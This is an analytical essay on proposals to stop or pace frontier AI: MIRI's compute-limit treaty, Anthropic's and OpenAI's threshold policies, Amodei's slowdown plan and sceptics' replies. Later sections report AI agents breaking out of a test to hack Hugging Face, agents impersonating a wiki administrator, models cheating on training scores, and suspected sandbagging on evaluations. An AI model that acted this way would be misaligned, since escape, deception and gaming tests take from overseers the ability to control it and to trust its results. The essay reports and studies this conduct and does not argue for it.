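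Scientist AI was still a research programme in November 2025, and Bengio accepted that the system might withhold information even if it didn't lie. A checker that withheld information about a danger could let a harmful action through. People could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. The paper says that preventing this would take security measures and laws as well as better engineering.

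Bengio also wants to keep the ability to switch AI systems off. He opposes giving them rights because, as Landymore reports in *Drive to Survive*, he thinks it would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down".

### Halting development by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, want to stop much earlier than Schmidt does. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. If they are right, a company that crosses the line by accident will not be able to learn from the mistake. They published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* alongside the book and described it as an illustrative example by people who are "not policymakers".

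Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) set out a detailed version of the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that engineers can't read a model's weights to predict how it will act in a new situation, or edit the weights to give it a particular goal. Developers still can't reliably stop their models from lying to users. The harder failures will probably appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from such a failure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend the claim that the problem is this hard, and most of the case for such a drastic treaty depends on that claim.

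They would limit the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which they measure in floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic:

| Operations in a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| below 10²² | no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | approval and monitoring |
| above 10²⁴ | banned |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations. To make the limits enforceable, it would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

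The ban would prohibit training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

An inspector can check a limit on computation much more easily than a condition like Schmidt's "which you can't control", and can do so before the training run is finished. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they set the limit low, which would block a lot of harmless training.

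They also argue that governments shouldn't wait and pause later, mainly because a later pause would have to control more. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, governments only have to police training. Afterwards, they also have to police everyone who might run the model, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Waiting also allows more time for chips to spread and for governments to build secret data centres. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so a government that plans to stop just before the line may cross it.

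Better algorithms make waiting even riskier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two years a run of 10²³ operations could produce what takes 10²⁴ today, and the ban wouldn't cover it. They would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

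MIRI distinguishes between halting AI development and being able to halt it. It wants countries to build an Off Switch, its term for the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for restricting dangerous AI, and expects an internationally coordinated halt to follow at some point. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) likewise suggest in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments prepare for a coordinated halt. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off-switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to openparliament.ca.

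Schmidt could accept the Off Switch without accepting the halt. He told ABC that somebody had better have a hand on the plug, but somebody has to build a way to shut the systems down first. Companies were still working on this in September 2026, when Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described some early products.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

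Many people who have never endorsed a detailed treaty have signed the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released it on 22 October 2025. The signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports the project.

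Almost 65,000 people had signed within the month, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gave a later count of 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Bengio, Hinton and Yao, who had taken part in the Beijing meeting, were among those who signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as signatories.

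In the launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice, though, developers would have to stop until they met the two conditions. Because one of these is public support, a company could prove its system safe and still have to wait.

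A poll that the institute published with the statement found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from the published results. The relevant finding is that 5% support the current unregulated development, but someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

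The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't mention any of Schmidt's four lines. It calls for prohibiting AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but doesn't specify how far short of that developers must stop or who decides whether scientists have reached a consensus. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released a month earlier, called on governments to negotiate limits on AI. The Statement on Superintelligence is better understood as a claim about who bears the burden of proof, and Bengio shares its view on that.

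### What a delay costs

A hypothetical example shows why these critics care so much about timing. Suppose an AI system's capability doubles every four months, and a government needs twelve months to shut the system down after it crosses a red line. The system's capability doubles three times in those twelve months, so by the time the government shuts it down, it is eight times as capable as it was when it crossed the line.

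During a delay, the system's capability grows by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time). The table gives this factor for other values, including the seven-month doubling time that Bengio cited in 2025.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |
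| 16 months | 4.9 times | 16 times | 256 times |

The example assumes that somebody notices the crossing on the day it happens. If noticing it takes four months, the delay is sixteen months and the factor is 16. The example also assumes that the developer keeps working at full speed while the government decides, that the pace stays constant, and that the order works as soon as it arrives. The result would be much better if the developer stopped voluntarily, and worse if self-improvement accelerated.

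The biggest assumption is that capability can double. The length of the tasks a system can complete is measurable, and a system that could handle one-day tasks when it reached the line would handle eight-day tasks by the time the order arrived. But it wouldn't necessarily be eight times as dangerous or eight times as hard to switch off. It might already have been impossible to switch off when it reached the line, or it might still be easy to switch off a year later.

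The calculation supports either an earlier line or a faster response, but it doesn't show that everyone should stop now. If capability doubles every four months and an order takes twelve months to take effect, a government that wanted to stop a system at the danger point would have to start when the system had an eighth of that capability. Schmidt could move his lines back by that much and keep the rest of his position. MIRI would answer that nobody knows where the danger point is, so nobody can work out what an eighth of that capability looks like.

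The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) has proposed a way to respond faster. Governments would agree in advance on technical benchmarks for a threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and hold a convention to draft treaties. Only countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. If the pause began within a month of the crossing, capability would have grown by a factor of only about 1.2 at the four-month pace. But the delegates would have very little time to write treaties on AI development, proliferation and much else.

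### Stopping under competition

Schmidt replied to Bengio that stopping doesn't work in a competitive market, and the record so far supports him. In March 2023, Bengio was a leading signatory of an open letter asking AI laboratories to wait six months before building their next models. "As you can guess, nobody paused," he told the TED audience.

Bengio and MIRI agree with Schmidt that one company or country can't solve the problem by stopping alone. When Bengio was asked how to convince the top laboratories not to develop agents, he answered, "We're not going to be able to do that." He said the laboratories' survival was at stake and only regulation could restrain them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, somebody else would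 probably catch up in a couple of years.

Schmidt wants guardrails, while advocates of an earlier stop want governments to reach a joint agreement early. A company that stops at the red line still needs its rivals to stop, so a late stop needs the same coordination as an early one, with less time to arrange it. Inspectors would still have to find the chips and verify that nobody was training in secret. They might have years to do that if they started early, but might have only months if they started at the line, while the systems kept improving.

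Waiting has one advantage, since a frightening incident might persuade governments to act. Stopping early is politically harder, although it is technically easier. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and they expect it to appear only if leaders come to understand the danger. They therefore propose proceeding in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as governments become willing to accept them.

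Schmidt's no-surprise rule for the United States and China would fit well as a first stage, but he hasn't proposed a second. At TED he said he expected rivals to reach a dangerous standoff over superintelligence in "probably five years", and added, "We have time for this conversation." If the clips from late November 2026 are genuine, less than twenty months later he was saying that self-improvement was already happening.

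## The case for continuing under safeguards, and the case against the lines themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI say that a dangerous new ability calls for stricter safeguards, closer monitoring and perhaps slower work on the next model, while the current one keeps running. They don't want the early halt that MIRI proposes, and they don't endorse Schmidt's shut-off. Some academics and journalists object to the lines themselves, arguing that most of the harm from AI occurs where people use it, so lines based on what a system can do in a laboratory miss most of the danger.

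### How a threshold policy works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists extra safeguards the company must introduce as its models reach set thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

A developer worried about biological weapons might set its threshold at a specific ability, such as guiding someone with a basic science degree through making a pathogen. Its staff test each new model for that ability. If the model has it, or the tests can't rule it out, the developer's policy requires safeguards such as filters on dangerous answers and tighter security around the weights. Managers then decide, based on how good the safeguards are, whether to release the model, offer it only to selected customers, or hold it back.

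A developer with such a policy expects to cross its thresholds, because it plans to build more capable models. Graduated safeguards have advantages over a shut-off. A filter on questions about pathogens lets a programmer keep using the model, while a shut-off stops everyone. Abilities also tend to grow gradually, so it is hard to decide where to set a single cut-off. Schmidt himself told Noema, "There won't be one day when we realize 'Oh, my God.'"

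The difficult case is a model that crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic used to have a full red line for this case, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

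The new rule follows the same logic as Schmidt's reply to Bengio. But it means Anthropic is least committed to pausing when the race is closest, which is when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since concluded that safety work can't keep up with the current pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

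He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are good enough to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would spend the time on alignment, testing, running laboratories more carefully and understanding what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

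The September essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as banks host supervisors. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

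OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the first step of Amodei's plan. The other steps depend on governments, but Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. The table compares them with what Anthropic has done voluntarily, drawing on the essay, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of a hostile ZeroHedge story.

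| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | an assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally | publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models | tests models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | outsiders with "employee-like access" | has begun working with them |
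| Speed limit on self-improvement | possibly a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successors | a 14-day wait, with safety work exempt |
| Pacing the frontier | safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further | delayed training its next model by at least six weeks; put general releases of new frontier models on hold |

The waiting period applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model has to wait before it helps build the next, the wait limits the number of generations per year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The rule makes little difference while building a model takes months. If AI systems could one day build a successor overnight, the wait would take up almost all the time between generations.

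A waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation is. Anthropic's version also covers only models that advance the frontier, so staff in a hurry would have a reason to class a new model as a minor update. But a waiting period is easy to check, like MIRI's limit on computation.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei suggests for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's delay could lengthen over time. The gap is understandable if a longer delay hurts a company more when its rivals don't have to wait. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks.

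Some of Amodei's proposals come close to a shut-off. In June he had written that governments should ensure that a model's release is "blocked or reversed" if the model fails high safety standards, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Reversing a release takes the model away from customers, but the developer could presumably keep running it internally, where it might help build the next one. The fifth principle could also stop a company from moving on to a more capable model for a long time if it can't meet the safety threshold, although it could keep the model it has.

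Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks for a clearer answer about a pause that included everyone. The argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and Amodei would have to rely on the benefits and on his confidence that AI can be made safe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of that confidence, or of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

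Other critics object to the plan from opposite directions. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, wants to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had not said how to restrain the officials who control the kill switch, and that the rules would favour companies with many lawyers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had partly addressed the first complaint in June by proposing safeguards against misuse of the government's blocking power alongside the power itself.

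### Would the safeguards hold?

A threshold policy lets the company that profits from a model write the threshold, run the tests and choose the safeguards, so the company can loosen the rules as its models approach the threshold. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that about eight months later, in an IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The order of events doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the pledge because it saw the threshold coming, but it did drop the pledge before anyone could test it at that threshold.

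Outside evaluators are supposed to prevent this kind of slippage, but their access has been incomplete. Anthropic commissioned a report on its use of AI in research from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR said Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind its estimate, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The stated reason was that the evidence could help competitors. Mowshowitz likewise says that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which is why evaluators haven't had the full access that companies promised.

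Mowshowitz also doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping its own policy alongside it. Independent audits would help only if the auditors could reject a report and enforce the rejection.

Companies do sometimes slow down without a binding rule. Anthropic says no incident prompted its training delay, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI also paused some of its work in 2026. But Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies kept releasing their most advanced models after September, and that Anthropic released two in November, the month it announced the delay.

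Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warns that training can produce models that cheat to get high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. No available fix is reliable yet, according to the summary of his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. If he is right, a policy can require safeguards against loss of control, but nobody yet knows how to build ones that work.

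Christiano would probably answer that AI development should slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and governance to "hit the brakes later when it counts". Schmidt should welcome that reason for slowing down.

### Pacing or pulling the plug

Nathan Gardels, who had interviewed Schmidt for Noema in 2024, returned to the subject two days after Amodei published his first essay. In the subtitle of *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, Gardels (2026) asked whether to "Pace the frontier" or pull the plug. He compared the choice to the one doctors face when a patient is brain-dead, except that this one arises when a machine's reasoning "comes alive" through self-improvement that no human mind guides. After the Hugging Face attack, he wrote, "This is the point where we have arrived".

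Gardels welcomed a slowdown but asked whether people could develop and enforce sufficient safeguards. He then returned to Schmidt's earlier answer, which was to unplug the systems. Schmidt raised unplugging as a question in the text Noema published in 2024, but Gardels presents it as an instruction in his essay, which links to a video clip of the interview. If the clip supports that wording, Schmidt was as blunt in the Noema interview as he was at Harvard.

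The quotation doesn't quite fit Gardels's argument, though, because he describes the danger as recursive self-improvement, while Schmidt was talking about agents that communicate in ways people can't understand. The July attack isn't clearly an example of either. The agents broke out of a test and coordinated with one another, which is alarming, but agents can do that without redesigning themselves or inventing a language.

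Pacing and unplugging are also compatible. Pacing is meant to give people more time before a system becomes dangerous, while unplugging is for a system that already is. A company could wait 90 days before using each new model in research and still switch one off on the tenth day if it misbehaved. Amodei's second essay discusses the waiting in some detail, but the published accounts of his five principles don't include a duty to switch off a running system.

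### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI that makes a master off switch seem necessary. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for large effects, though they expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

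They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with those methods, and getting people to adopt the products. A laboratory can improve a method quickly, but factories took nearly 40 years to show the benefits of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was unsafe to let them learn from crashes. On this view, the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, and the speed of laboratory progress matters much less than Schmidt or Amodei thinks.

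One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing but didn't help with new patients. The tool couldn't redesign itself, invent a language, fire a weapon or copy itself, so it wouldn't have crossed any of Schmidt's lines.

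Narayanan and Kapoor approve of some off switches, such as the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading may have helped send share prices plunging. A circuit breaker automatically stops trading in a particular market when prices move too far, and regulators don't have to decide whether the software has escaped human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore counts most against Schmidt's line on self-improvement, because they deny in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, that any capability threshold brings sudden impacts. It hardly affects his line on weapons, because giving a system access to a weapon is a decision about deployment.

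*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies, because a slow change can still lead to something new. Electricity also spread slowly, but an AI system, unlike a dynamo, can plan an attack on a website to find out how its engineers are grading it.

### Whether the warnings flatter the industry

Journalists have also objected that warnings like these advertise the product, since an AI that might overthrow humanity is presumably also capable of useful office work. Quartz said that an earlier Amodei essay on AI's dangers "also reads as a positioning statement". Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom", and notes that the METR report on Anthropic's accelerating research came out shortly before the company went public, seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Schmidt,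 who owns part of Anthropic and has defence interests, is open to the same suspicion.

The criticism gives readers a good reason to want evidence from someone other than the seller, especially when the seller has redacted its own, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that some people suspect the opposite motive, that companies want a slowdown to escape the cost of an unwinnable race. A theory of motives that can explain both racing and slowing down doesn't predict much. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to Actualno, so the delay may have cost shareholders less than it seems, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

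A related complaint, made by Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, is that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Schmidt's phrase "decide to exfiltrate themselves" is open to this criticism, but he could replace it with "copy their weights to an outside computer without authorisation" and keep the same red line. Breakthrough Journal, which is sceptical of talk about AI catastrophe, accepts that software can do "terrible damage" without being autonomous.

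### What the sceptics make of 2026

The Hugging Face attack was awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because it happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, before any customer had used them for that work. They responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

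They still regard the attack as mainly a failure of security. Alignment makes a model less likely to try something harmful, while control puts barriers around it in case it tries anyway. They say OpenAI hadn't used known control methods that would have prevented the attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to spend more on control, and they warn that today's methods won't keep working as agents improve unless that investment continues.

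They also say the attack supports their view that AI develops continuously enough to give people warning, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. Christiano, however, thinks the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control.

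Another incident suggests that people shouldn't count on being warned promptly. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May, some of them posed as its administrator by using a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e" in the username. Moody reports that the public learned of this only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months. The agents' mistakes may leave evidence, but that is little help to outsiders if the company that finds it doesn't disclose it.

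The sceptics have a stronger reply on research automation. In a late September note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI now leads, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. Many software companies already have AI write nearly all their code, he said, but they ship products only moderately faster and still need people for the work between the tasks. That precedent is reassuring about jobs but less so about AI research, where METR's November study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

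Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, so he makes an exception for "full RSI", a closed loop of recursive self-improvement with no people in it. He says full RSI is arguably a more important and more tractable target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. Although he is one of the leading sceptics, his position here is close to Schmidt's first line, at least as Schmidt stated it at TED.

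OpenAI said in a post Narayanan quoted that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today, and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, but it also warns against rules so broad that they "pathologize" any use of AI to improve AI, which has long been ordinary practice. A workable law would have to distinguish a company whose AI does most of the research from one whose staff have stopped directing it.

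## Can anyone tell when AI is improving itself?

A company can use AI to build better AI in several ways. Its engineers can ask a model to write code, which they then check. They can give the model a research question and let it run the experiments, or let it choose the questions too. They can also set up a loop in which each model designs, trains and tests its successor without anyone having to step in. People call all of these self-improvement, but the two phrases Schmidt has used to explain his red line cover different ones.

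| What the AI does | What people still do | "Learning on its own" | "Which you can't control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes code for AI developers | decide what to build, and check it | no | no |
| runs experiments under direction | choose the question and judge the answer | yes, if it works unattended | no |
| chooses the research | approve or veto its plans | yes | only if they can no longer judge the plans |
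| builds its successors in a loop | nothing routine | yes | yes, unless they can still stop it and would know when to |

At his Kennedy School appearance, Schmidt used the phrase "learning on its own". This would apply to a model that a researcher leaves running over the weekend to look for a faster way to train a small network, even though she decides on Monday what to try next. Anyone who used the phrase as the trigger for unplugging a system would have to unplug ordinary research tools.

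The TED phrase, "which you can't control", is much better, but it makes the line depend on the people as well as the machine. Two companies could run identical software and only one of them cross the line, because its staff stopped following the AI's changes months ago and now approve everything. Staff at the other company still read each change the AI proposes and reject some of them. Testing the AI alone would not reveal this difference.

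OpenAI and Google both say that people are still involved. In the September post that Narayanan quoted, OpenAI also warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AI does more of it, and could lose practical control, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A company could lose control that way without deciding to remove people from the process.

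Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times in November that AI models are increasingly helping to build their successors. He said this was driving the recent leap in the abilities of Google's Gemini models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He added that Google would keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control. By his account, Google has arguably crossed Schmidt's ABC line but not his TED line.

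### The developers' own thresholds

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it is capable of "fully automated AI R&D", meaning research and development that needs no people.

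OpenAI would recognise the Critical level by either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies that it originally took about twenty weeks.

At the High level, OpenAI requires only tighter security controls. At Critical, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. This is the closest any of these companies comes to Schmidt's red line on self-improvement. But the halt stops work on new models and doesn't require OpenAI to switch off the model that reached Critical. It ends when OpenAI decides that its safeguards are adequate.

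OpenAI has faced a similar decision in cybersecurity, where its framework includes the same promise for the Critical level. In August 2026 it concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, held back its largest planned run, and suspended many Astra-related projects until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. By 17 November it was selling two models that it rates Critical for cybersecurity. A Critical rating for self-improvement would probably lead to a similar pause of some weeks, followed by new safeguards.

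*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, criticises OpenAI's Critical level mainly because it would come too late. One sign of that level is a superhuman AI scientist, which is by definition already better at research than the people supervising it. The other sign takes several months to appear, and during that time AI advances at five times its 2024 rate. If "several months" means six, AI would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate, which the post rounds to three. In OpenAI's example of four weeks per generation, the company would have built about six generations of models before the halt began.

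The same contributor points to a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them. OpenAI would have to admit the reduction publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk". These conditions limit OpenAI, but it judges the risk itself, and a competitor is most likely to trigger the clause in a close race.

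Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's fivefold acceleration. Its policy refers to AI dramatically accelerating progress, which the LessWrong contributor describes as a twofold acceleration. Reaching that threshold would bring stricter safeguards, but not necessarily a halt, because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning, but it is harder to tell when it has been crossed. The contributor cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast training algorithms improve. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, presumably for each doubling in efficiency, so the two ends differ by a factor of about three. With that much uncertainty, a fivefold acceleration would eventually be detectable, but a twofold one might not be. OpenAI also doesn't define a "generational" improvement or say how to compare one release with another,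 so its staff could argue for a long time about whether even a large acceleration counts.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the first released model to reach one of the company's self-improvement levels. Astra is meant for difficult projects, and OpenAI launched it alongside GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on both models, rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. None of the GPT-5.6 models OpenAI introduced in June reached High.

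Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests it used:

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | initial | work out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | initial | write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | secondary | cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
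| PostTrainBench Lite | secondary | improve an already trained model at one task, within a fixed budget of time and computing |
| MLE-Bench Revised | secondary | train a model on data from a competition and compete against reference solutions |

All five tests use tasks with a clear goal. They measure whether a model can write code and run experiments under direction, but not whether it can decide which research is worth doing. They also don't measure how much more a researcher gets done with the model, although that is roughly how OpenAI defines High. Somebody at OpenAI had to judge that these scores amounted to giving everyone a mid-career assistant. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model internally, which outsiders don't have.

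He also calls Astra's NanoGPT score "a huge jump" and takes it as a sign that once AI is good enough at a task, it quickly goes from not very helpful to very helpful. A company could therefore see modest scores for several releases and then find that its next model is suddenly useful for research. Some other scores fell, and Mowshowitz wishes OpenAI were more curious about why.

The difference between the two models is smaller than their ratings suggest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sol scores within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. Mowshowitz notes that the gap is also very small on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's general capability index. Many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model for technical and non-technical work. So Sol, which OpenAI rates below High, may be speeding up a good deal of the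 company's work, perhaps more than Astra does if staff use it more. One model's capability rating is therefore a poor guide to how much AI is helping the organisation.

OpenAI calls Astra the first model it is deploying *externally* that meets the High level. That wording doesn't rule out an earlier High model that it didn't release, and the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety. Unreleased models matter more for self-improvement than for other risks. A model that helps with hacking mostly becomes dangerous once outsiders can use it, but a model that helps build AI can start on its successor months before customers see it. The public usually learns a model's rating when it goes on sale, which is too late to find out that it has crossed the self-improvement line.

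OpenAI has partly addressed that. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the launch, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. If anyone at OpenAI noticed a loss of control in time, it would probably be at one of these earlier stages.

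### Tests that a model can spoil

A rating can be too low if the model holds back during the test. Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in an evaluation, and Mowshowitz suspects that it sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on some of the biology tests. OpenAI's own high-level biology scores fell slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in its own evaluation. Differences between the tests could explain this without sandbagging, but the conflicting results still show that a conclusion can depend heavily on who does the testing. Mowshowitz mentions no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

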